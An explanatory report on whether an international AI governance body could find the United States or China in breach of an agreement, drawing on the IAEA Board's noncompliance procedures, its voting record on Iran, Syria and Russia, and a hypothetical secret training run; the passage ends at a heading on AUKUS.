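# Could an International Body Find a Major AI Power in Noncompliance?

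## What is a finding of noncompliance, and which AI rules could one be made under?

A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision by an authorized body that a state has broken its obligations under an international agreement. The best-known examples come from nuclear arms control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants, and if a government has hidden material or turned the inspectors away, a board of member states can vote to declare it in breach. An agreement limiting advanced AI would need a similar procedure, because without one its members could do little more than accuse each other of violations. The conduct of the United States and China would matter most, since their companies build the most capable systems, and both countries are strong enough to ignore or punish a body that rules against them.

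### From suspicion to consequences

Most procedures run through five steps, though agreements give them different names and sometimes merge two of them.

1. Detection. An inspector finds an undeclared room, a satellite photographs a new building, an insider talks, or one member passes on intelligence about another.
2. Secretariat report. The body's permanent staff, its secretariat, ask the state for an explanation, seek access, and write down what they could and could not confirm.
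3. Board decision. A committee of member states reads the report and decides whether the facts amount to a breach. This decision is the finding.
4. Referral. The board passes the matter to a body with more power, usually the UN Security Council.
5. Consequences. The state may lose voting rights, face sanctions, negotiate its way back into compliance, or suffer nothing at all.

Politics enters the process most openly when the board decides. Inspectors can report that some material is missing, but diplomats decide whether to call that a breach, and their countries' alliances can influence that decision.

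A finding differs from an accusation, which any state can make on its own. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia's army had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened no official investigation (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). Russia was therefore accused and sanctioned without a finding. Sometimes the reverse happens, and a board declares a breach that has little consequence for the offender.

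A court decides disputes between parties that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judges have to give legal reasons for their judgments. A board, by contrast, consists of governments, which may vote according to their interests.

### The IAEA, the NPT and the veto

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A Director General leads its staff. Its 35-member Board of Governors makes findings of noncompliance, and has made them against only a handful of countries, none of them a great power.

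Much of the agency's inspection work serves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify their compliance.

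Those five, with Russia in the Soviet seat, are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The Council has fifteen members and can order sanctions that bind every UN member. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against, so any one of the five can veto it.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. After it reported Iran to the Council in the 2000s, the Council imposed sanctions, and the negotiations that followed produced the 2015 nuclear deal. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons ban, but Russia backed Syria in the Council, which, Wasil writes, prevented stricter enforcement. In both cases, the last two steps went only as far as the permanent members allowed.

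### What AI commitments exist in December 2026

No agreement known to be in force lets an international body find the United States or China in breach of a limit on AI. The existing commitments are a human rights treaty, some recent understandings between the two countries, and a voluntary pact between the White House and six companies.

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States was among the first signatories and China was not, but signing alone does not bind a state to a treaty's terms. The convention does not limit how powerful an AI system may be, excludes national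 defence, and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. Parties report to a conference of all the members, which can help them settle disputes amicably. If two parties disagree about whether one has complied, they negotiate or choose another peaceful means of settling the dispute, and no body votes on whether there was a breach.

Washington and Beijing have done more, most of it in the past seven months. They held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society's analysis of the new dialogue that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the new dialogue as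 a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

The dialogue has since become somewhat more concrete. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks would also cover shared testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two presidents met again on November 19, in Shenzhen, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent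 says* (2026), Bessent said one of the understandings was that a human should always be involved before either side launches a major military operation.

A state could break that last promise, but Bessent named no inspector to check it and no body to hear a complaint. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Xi urged coordination on safety at the Shenzhen meeting, while Trump declared his opposition to global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

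A treaty with a board seems some way off. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least a year or two and to yield a loose set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures. It attributes this partly to the fact that, in both countries, the officials who know how to test advanced models are mostly not the ones with authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, evaluates leading companies' models under voluntary arrangements but has no say over whether they are released. An international secretariat would have to work with these offices.

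The third commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is between the US government and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and summarizes it as telling the companies to police themselves. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Even a strict outside auditor could fault only a company, and the accord contains no promise by the United States to another state.

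The same limit applies to the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. The European Commission can fine a developer under the Act but cannot use it to find the United States or China in breach. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue, but gave neither the power to judge anyone. Researchers have published the full text of a proposed agreement to hold back superintelligence, which would go further, but no government has adopted it.

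### Why people keep proposing an "IAEA for AI"

There is no AI procedure to study, so most writers turn to the nuclear one. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI called for an IAEA-like body in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons. The comparison appeals because both technologies could bring large benefits but could also harm whole societies, and in both cases two rival powers compete for the lead. Wasil's more practical reason is that the IAEA is one of the few international bodies that carry out inspections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, assesses research, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, conducts it.

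The best candidate for inspection in AI is hardware. To train a model, developers pass huge amounts of data through it and adjust its internal numbers after each pass. The total calculation this takes is called training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or ten thousand times as much. These figures come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which makes the fullest case for basing an international agency's work on compute.

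Belfield argues that training at this scale is physical, expensive and hard to hide. It needs vast numbers of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, and very few companies can make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Compute also gives regulators a number they can act on early. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after training, so they have used compute as a stand-in, with 10²⁶ FLOP as a common threshold for closer scrutiny. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI used that figure. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the review scheme he signed in June 2026 is voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review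 he abolished*, 2026).

Critics reply that software is hard to count because a trained model is a file that an employee can copy, unlike uranium, which an inspector can weigh. The chips used to train it also have many harmless uses, because AI, unlike a warhead, is used throughout the economy. Belfield's answer covers only large training runs, and he concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread one run across many sites. This concession matters because each gain in efficiency lets a developer build a more capable model under the same limit. A board could therefore find that a state had complied with an agreement that no longer restrained it.

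Disagreement about the danger may be the harder problem. The states that founded the IAEA had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas credible experts still dispute whether and when the worst harms from AI might come. Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Any such disagreement over AI would affect a board's votes, because a government that never believed in a limit has little reason to vote against a friendly state that exceeded it.

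Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology remains useful even where the two differ, partly because we can learn from nuclear methods that would fail for AI. This seems right for findings of noncompliance, since voting against a powerful state is about as awkward whether the issue is uranium or chips.

### A hypothetical case: the secret training run

Suppose that the United States, China and several dozen other states have joined an agreement that forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without prior approval. The number comes from the old American threshold, but the example doesn't depend on it. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A data centre with 100,000 of them would cross the limit in about a month.

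Other members begin to suspect either the United States or China. Satellite images show a site with cooling equipment for far more chips than its owner declared. An engineer who has left the country says the site spent five weeks on a single training run. The government replies that the chips were serving existing models to customers, which the agreement allows. It offers inspectors a tour but withholds the computer logs, saying they contain commercial and military secrets.

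The secretariat can now confirm that the chips exist, but not that the training run took place. Secret uranium enrichment tends to leave particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, while a finished training run leaves only a file and an electricity bill. Belfield describes one technique that might have helped, in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. But the members would have had to agree to it beforehand, and it cannot detect a run that has already ended.

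The staff must decide how firmly to word an inconclusive report, and the board must then vote on it, possibly with the accused state present. If the board finds a breach and refers the matter to the Security Council, the accused state can veto any action the Council proposes. If a company carried out the run without telling its government, the board must also decide how far the state is responsible.

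### Two views of what a finding would achieve

Many people think a finding in a case like this would be futile or harmful. Great powers protect their allies, as Russia protected Syria, and leave agreements that no longer suit them, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 after a change of president. On this view, the United States or China would respond to a vote against it with a veto and resentment, and might withdraw from an agreement that could not do without it.

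Others think such findings are possible and worth having if the rules suit the purpose. Drafters can settle in advance whether the accused state votes, how large a majority the board needs, who writes the report, and what members may do if the Security Council is deadlocked. An agreement also doesn't have to last forever to be useful. Wasil argues that compliance always rises and falls, and that the aim should be to gain enough time for research on how to control advanced systems.

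The two camps also tend to assume different purposes for a finding. If the purpose is to punish, the Security Council veto can largely prevent that. But every other member also learns from a finding that a competitor has crossed the limit, and learns it from a more credible source than a rival's accusation. Governments can act on it without asking the Council.

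## How does the IAEA Board find a state in noncompliance, and whom has it found?

Findlay (2015) wrote in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the IAEA had more experience with noncompliance cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Its founding treaty, the Statute, covers the procedure in a single paragraph that leaves out much of what a board would need to know in a hard case. Diplomats in Vienna have filled the gaps with precedents. Anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI has to decide how many of those precedents to adopt along with the Statute's text.

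### The procedure on paper

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds noncompliance, it calls on the state to correct it immediately and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, can suspend a persistent violator, but only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of those voting agree.

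The Statute uses "shall" for each reporting step, which suggests that a finding automatically goes to the UN. The safeguards agreements that states later signed under the NPT give the Board more discretion. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, it "may" make the same report, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Separately, under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, the agency notifies the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. Findlay suggests that the Board could use this article when it strongly suspects noncompliance but lacks proof.

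In June 2025 the Board used all three provisions against Iran at once. In its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board declared Iran noncompliant under Article XII.C. It also said that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. But the Board left the timing of any report to a later meeting, and then postponed that decision at four more meetings.

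The Board reported Iran in September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding it in noncompliance. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored both the resolution containing the finding and the one reporting it. In their joint statement introducing the second, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they called reporting a "mandatory obligation" and acknowledged that the Board had deferred it to give Iran time to change course. Although the Board "shall" report noncompliance, in practice it has decided when to do so.

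### No agreed definition

No treaty or IAEA rule defines noncompliance. The safeguards agreements under the NPT do not use the word, and neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to agree on a meaning. The secretariat's glossary, which has no legal force, defines noncompliance as a violation of a safeguards agreement, a definition Findlay calls circular. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, lists the glossary's examples in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). They range from diverting nuclear material to interfering with the agency's equipment, but they do not show how serious a breach has to be before the Board should act.

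The Board therefore decides case by case what counts as noncompliance and how much proof to require. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer verify that fuel was staying in peaceful use at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. He made clear that he was not reporting a breach, both countries accepted extra safeguards, and the matter ended there. In its 2025 resolution on Iran, the Board made a similar inability to verify a finding in its own right. The cases are not strictly parallel, since the agreements with India and Pakistan covered only particular plants, but they show that similar verification failures can lead to different outcomes.

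The Syrian case tested how much proof the Board needs to find noncompliance. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and Syria removed the debris before inspectors began asking questions. It then refused most cooperation. In May 2011 the Director General reported that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". One of the agency's section heads thought this impossible on engineering grounds, but the safeguards department overruled him after hearing his argument. About two weeks after the report, the Board found Syria in noncompliance for failing to declare the reactor. Findlay relays the view of former American and IAEA officials that acting on a best assessment instead of definitive proof was new for the agency. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, would have demanded a special inspection first, because a Syrian refusal would have made the case much stronger.

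The secret training run imagined in the previous section would leave similarly indirect evidence. An AI agreement could define its central breach more precisely than the nuclear texts do, but its board would still have to decide how much proof to require and how to treat lesser failures, such as a late declaration or a refused visit.

### Seats and votes

Article VI of the IAEA Statute sets out two ways to fill the Board's 35 seats. The outgoing Board fills 13 each year by designating the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced state from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Twenty of those seats are divided in fixed numbers among the seven regions other than North America, and the states that fill them cannot run for the same kind of seat again immediately. The Statute reserves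 no designated seat for a named country, but a state that remains among the most advanced can expect to be designated each year. If an AI body copied this article, the United States and China could expect to sit on the board that judged them for as long as they led in AI.

Each Board member has one vote, although under the Statute a member that owes two years' contributions normally loses it. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* list the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, among them the budget and the choice of Director General. Findings of noncompliance are not on the list, so a simple majority is enough, and no member has a veto. Two-thirds of the Governors must be present, but only yes and no votes count towards the result. A tie defeats the proposal. The voting rules do not stop an accused state on the Board from voting on its own case.

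Because abstentions are not counted, the Board was able to find Syria in noncompliance by 17 votes to six, although 17 was less than half its membership. A government that dislikes a finding but does not want to defend the accused state can abstain and let it pass. States that want to protect the accused could try to make findings require a two-thirds majority, since the Board can add new categories of question to the two-thirds rule by a simple majority.

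Governors prefer to decide by consensus, a practice they call the "spirit of Vienna". They negotiate until nobody objects, and vote only when consensus is clearly out of reach.

### The findings

Counted generously, the Board has made seven findings against six states. Votes in the table run in the order for, against, abstained.

| State | Date | Vote | Ground | What the Board did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
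| Iraq | July 18, 1991 | Passed with more support than any later contested finding | Secret work towards nuclear weapons | Reported Iraq to the Security Council, which had already ordered it to disarm |
| Romania | June 1992 | No vote and no resolution | Undeclared laboratory work on reprocessing in 1985 | Reported it to the Council for information only |
| North Korea | April 1, 1993 | 28–2–4 | Refusal of a special inspection after its declaration did not match inspectors' results | Reported it to the Council |
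| Libya | March 10, 2004 | Consensus | A secret weapons programme that Libya had agreed to give up | Reported it to the Council for information only |
| Iran | September 24, 2005 | 22–1–12 | Years of undeclared nuclear work | Waited, then reported it to the Council in February 2006 |
| Syria | June 9, 2011 | 17–6–11, one absent | Failure to declare a probable reactor | Reported it to the Council |
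| Iran | June 12, 2025 | 19–3–11, two not voting | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites | Waited, then reported it to the Council on September 9, 2026 |

Sources disagree about which states belong on this list. Findlay counts Romania and Libya among the states found in noncompliance, while UNIDIR counts only the other four and treats these two as having already corrected their violations. After Romania's communist regime fell, the new government told the IAEA about its predecessor's experiments and asked for an inspection. The Board's chair then simply took note of the Director General's oral report on "non-compliance by the former regime".

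The Board's latest noncompliance finding against Iran dates from June 2025, although Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) puts it in June 2026. In its resolution of June 12, 2025, the Board "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 constitute noncompliance. In its resolution of June 10, 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied the breach over the past 12 months.

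The year of the finding matters because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the 2025 vote, as Murphy (2026) noted for Reuters, and the United States soon joined. The Board condemned what Iran had done before the attacks. Dating the finding to 2026 makes it look like a response to Iran's later refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

On September 9, 2026, the Board voted separately to report its existing finding on Iran to the UN Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and one member could not vote because it was in arrears, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. China, Russia and Niger voted against. It was the Board's first report of Iran to the Council in 20 years, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions in the Council.

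The Board did not find South Korea or Egypt in noncompliance. In 2004 the secretariat reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium, and soon afterwards that Egypt had failed to declare some experiments with nuclear material. The Board considered both cases a serious concern but did not report either to the Security Council. UNIDIR attributes the different outcomes across all eight cases reported by 2020 to how serious each breach was and what the state did to fix it. That explains why South Korea fared better than North Korea, but it explains less well why South Korea fared better than Romania, whose laboratory work was also small and whose new government had reported it voluntarily.

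### Who votes for and against

The United States and its allies form the core of support for contested findings. In 2011 the yes votes on Syria came from the 13 sponsors (12 Western states and South Korea) and from Japan, Singapore, Cameroon and the United Arab Emirates. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted no. Russia and China voted no again on Iran in June 2025, joined only by Burkina Faso, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

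Russia and China have not always voted against noncompliance findings, and both abstained on the first one against Iran, in 2005. Whenever both have opposed a finding, they have lost, with at most six votes against it, including their own. Protecting an ally is much harder on the Board than on the UN Security Council, where each has a veto.

How strong a finding looks depends on how uncommitted states vote. Support fell with each contested finding from Iraq to Syria. In *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, Findlay (2016) linked this decline mainly to the split between Western countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states. He also gave a less political explanation, that the cases had become more technical and the evidence more ambiguous, so a Governor might abstain out of honest doubt.

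The latest Iran votes suggest that states that abstain can later be brought to vote yes. In November 2025 a resolution demanding information from Iran passed with 19 votes for, three against and 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. The June 2026 resolution got 21 votes and the September report 23, while abstentions fell to ten and then eight. The Board's membership changes only after the General Conference, late each September, so the same 35 states were on the Board for all three decisions. In ten months a net four of them moved from abstaining to voting yes, as Iran continued to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites. American lobbying may have helped, but the shift still shows that votes are not fixed by bloc.

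Some states have also changed their positions. Argentina, Chile and Peru abstained on Syria in 2011 but co-sponsored the resolution to report Iran in 2026. Romania, which was once accused itself, also co-sponsored the 2026 resolution.

No permanent member of the Security Council appears in the table, largely because the NPT does not oblige those five to accept full safeguards. The states in the table were often in a weak position when the Board acted. Iraq had just lost a war and was under binding orders from the Security Council. Romania and Libya were cooperating. Only North Korea, Iran and Syria could resist, and none of them had anything like the trade, aid and alliances that the United States or China could use to reward Board members for abstaining.

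The voting record also suggests that the United States would be harder to find in noncompliance than China. The United States has sponsored every finding and report on Iran since 2025, and was among the sponsors on Syria. A case against China could start with much the same coalition, but a case against the United States would lack the country that usually helps assemble the votes, and probably many of its allies. This is an inference from nuclear cases, and a Chinese breach of an AI agreement might divide those allies more than Syria's reactor did.

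### Is the Board too political?

Accused states and their supporters say the process is political. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the September 2026 resolution a "political tool". China, Russia and Iran said in a joint statement that reporting Iran had no legal basis and risked politicizing what should be a technical matter, Arms Control Today reports. An Iranian spokesman complained that the Board demanded access to the sites without acknowledging that American and Israeli attacks had made access unsafe, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). He had a point at least about appearances, because the United States was helping to judge a country with which it was at war.

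Politics has also affected when the Board makes a finding. In 2003 the Bush administration pressed for a formal declaration of Iranian noncompliance so that the case would go to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate with Tehran and did not want a declaration yet. The Director General reported "breaches" and avoided the word "noncompliance", as did the Board, which made the finding only in 2005. Iran's conduct was the same under either label, so the Board was deciding when a finding would be useful.

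Findlay accepts most of this but draws a different lesson. He argues that politics is inevitable because governments with different interests and allegiances make the final judgment. He doubts that a careful definition of noncompliance would help, since states would still disagree over how to apply it in marginal cases. He wants the Board to stay free to try diplomatic and technical solutions, and the secretariat to protect the process by staying neutral and getting its facts right.

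He is surely correct on the first point. The Statute gives the decision to governments, so anyone who complains that it is not purely technical is objecting to the Statute's design. The Board also had grounds for its 2025 case, because the secretariat had already concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The charge of unequal treatment is more damaging. The Board has no written standard for calling one country's secret experiments noncompliance and another's a serious concern, so an accused state will always be able to name another that was treated more leniently.

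The Board's flexibility has had mixed results. It let the Board acknowledge breaches by Romania and Libya without punishing governments that were already correcting them. With Iran, by the sponsors' own account, more than a year of patience brought no improvement in cooperation. An AI board would need some flexibility, if only to deal sensibly with honest mistakes, but states with the most supporters on the board could exploit it most easily. Iran had few supporters and got fifteen months between the finding and the report, whereas the United States or China might get the finding itself postponed for as long as the board's uncommitted members preferred not to vote.

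## Can the IAEA judge the nuclear powers themselves?

The IAEA's Board has never had to vote on whether the United States or China broke its safeguards obligations, partly because neither country has many. Under Article III of the NPT, only the non-nuclear-weapon states must sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states sign much looser voluntary offer agreements, and each decides what to offer for safeguards.

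### What the five nuclear powers offer

Under its agreement with the IAEA, the United States gives the agency a list of facilities, leaving out any with "direct national security significance". The United States and Britain both make all their civilian facilities eligible for inspection, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The IAEA then picks which facilities to inspect, and its inspectors follow the same procedures there as in Japan or Brazil.

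The United States can take a site off the list at any time, normally with advance notice but without it in exceptional circumstances. It can also move nuclear material from an inspected plant to a site that is not on the list, as long as it tells the IAEA first. For 2022 the IAEA reported no such withdrawals in France, Russia or Britain, which suggests that there were some in the United States and China.

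In 2024 only ten facilities in the five countries were under safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to a survey by Hiroshima Prefecture (2026). France and Britain had three each, China two, and Russia and the United States one each. Worldwide, inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities that year. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection, but the agency chose three and spent 61 person-days there.

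The IAEA has little reason to do more. Inspections in Japan help show that Japan is not building a bomb, but the United States already has thousands of nuclear weapons, and the NPT lets it keep them. The United States offered to accept inspections to persuade other countries to join the treaty, by showing them that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The two sides also recorded in their agreement that the IAEA should not spend more than necessary on carrying it out.

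All five countries have also signed additional protocols, which in most other countries give inspectors access to places beyond the usual inspection points. The American protocol gives similar access, the French and British protocols give limited access, and the Chinese and Russian protocols give none.

In theory, the United States could still breach the agreement by removing material from an inspected plant without telling the IAEA, falsifying its accounts or repeatedly rejecting the inspectors it is offered. The Board could then determine that there had been "non-compliance" and take its usual steps, up to reporting the matter to the Security Council. The United States has therefore accepted in writing that a simple majority of the Board could find it in breach and that, unlike other disputes under the agreement, a dispute over that finding could not go to arbitration.

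Each of the five nuclear powers risks little by accepting the IAEA's judgment, because its safeguards obligations are so easy to meet. A government that wants to withdraw its uranium from safeguards only has to give notice, so it would break the agreement only through carelessness or unusual secrecy. The IAEA's yearly conclusion about the five is correspondingly narrow. For 2024 it found no sign that anyone had removed safeguarded material without declaring it, a finding that leaves out nearly everything in their weapons programmes.

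### The disarmament promise and the Marshall Islands

In return for keeping their weapons, the five nuclear powers promised, like every other party to the NPT, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Article VI contains this promise, but the treaty created no body to decide whether a government has kept it. UNIDIR explains that the IAEA cannot decide this either, because it is not an NPT body and can judge only safeguards obligations. The treaty's members hold a review conference roughly every five years, but they work by consensus. In 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

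That left the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In a 1996 advisory opinion, its judges had unanimously agreed that states must pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to do this. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the claims against the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea did not proceed.

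India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so only the British case could test Article VI itself. In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without considering whether the three governments had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because its earlier statements had been too general to make the governments aware that it was accusing them.

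In the British case the judges split eight to eight on this point, and the court's president, who was French, used his casting vote to dismiss the case. The judges from all five nuclear-weapon states voted to dismiss it. Judges do not represent their governments, and the Japanese and Italian judges also voted to dismiss it, but a small state considering a similar claim would find little encouragement in the result.

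In February 2017, Britain made a second attempt much harder by changing the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. Under the new terms, no state can bring a claim against it over nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part.

### Russia and the Ukrainian nuclear plants

The IAEA Board came closest to confronting a great power when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant on the first day, February 24, 2022, and two days later Poland and Canada requested an emergency meeting, according to the Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a resolution* (2022). On March 3 the Board passed a resolution, *The safety, security and safeguards implications of the situation in Ukraine* (2022), in which it deplored Russia's forceful seizure of nuclear facilities and expressed grave concern that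 Russia's aggression was keeping inspectors from doing their work fully and safely. The next day Russian troops took Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant.

In September 2022 the Board called on Russia to cease all actions at Zaporizhzhia, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia*. In the IAEA's November 2022 resolution, the Board complained that Russia "has not heeded" its calls, told Russia to withdraw its military and other personnel from the plant, and rejected Russia's claim to own it. Seven countries abstained, including India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN nuclear watchdog board again urges Russia to end actions* (2022).

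By March 2026 the Board had passed seven resolutions on Ukraine. The votes on five of them were as follows.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Russia, China |
| September 2022 | 26 | 2 | 7 | Russia, China |
| November 17, 2022 | 24 | 2 | 7 | Russia, China |
| March 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Russia, China |
| March 5, 2026 | 20 | 4 | 10 | Russia, China, United States, Niger |

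In March 2026 the United States voted against one of these resolutions for the first time, as Murphy (2026) reported in *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine’s power grid*. American diplomats called the resolution unnecessary and said it did not help achieve peace. Its text was milder than earlier ones, which may be why South Africa, which abstained throughout 2022, voted for it.

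The United States, Russia and China all voted no on the same day and lost. This is some evidence that a majority of governments on a board will defy the strongest states even when those states agree. But the majority risked little, because the Board was restating a position it had taken six times before and nobody proposed any penalty.

Russia still held the Zaporizhzhia plant in late November 2026, when the plant again lost its outside power supply, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that all six reactors are in cold shutdown and that the plant had to rely on emergency diesel generators for the 28th time since the invasion. The IAEA was trying to arrange its ninth local ceasefire so that engineers could repair the line.

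The agency's staff have achieved more than the Board's demands have. They have kept a rotating team at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022, as Bandouil notes in *US joins Russia, China in opposing IAEA resolution*. In 2024 inspectors did enough checks across Ukraine to reach their usual yearly conclusion about its nuclear material. This access depended on Russian cooperation, which the Director General had to negotiate. The resolutions may have helped him negotiate, but it is hard to tell how much.

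The Board did not find Russia in noncompliance with safeguards. It would have struggled to, because Ukraine's safeguards agreement covers the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Russia's own agreement covers only the facilities Russia chooses to list. Russia was therefore preventing inspections that Ukraine was obliged to allow.

Applying the usual test could even have put the blame on Ukraine. In *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, Fisher and Mayhew reject defining noncompliance as any case in which the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. They consider this too broad because it could include a country whose plants are in a war zone or on territory another state has annexed. Ukraine had already faced a milder version of this problem when the IAEA could not draw its "broader conclusion" for 2020 that all of the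 country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The United States and the European Union had to point out that Russia's occupation of Crimea and Russian-backed forces in the east were to blame.

Russia and China say that the Board had no authority to pass these resolutions. In 2022 China's ambassador in Vienna said that the first one had "obviously gone beyond the IAEA's mandate", according to Ahram Online. World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia* reported that his Russian counterpart said much the same of the 20 governments that supported the March 2024 resolution. They have a better case on who owns the plant, which is a territorial question, than on blocked inspections, which are plainly the agency's concern.

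### China and the AUKUS submarines

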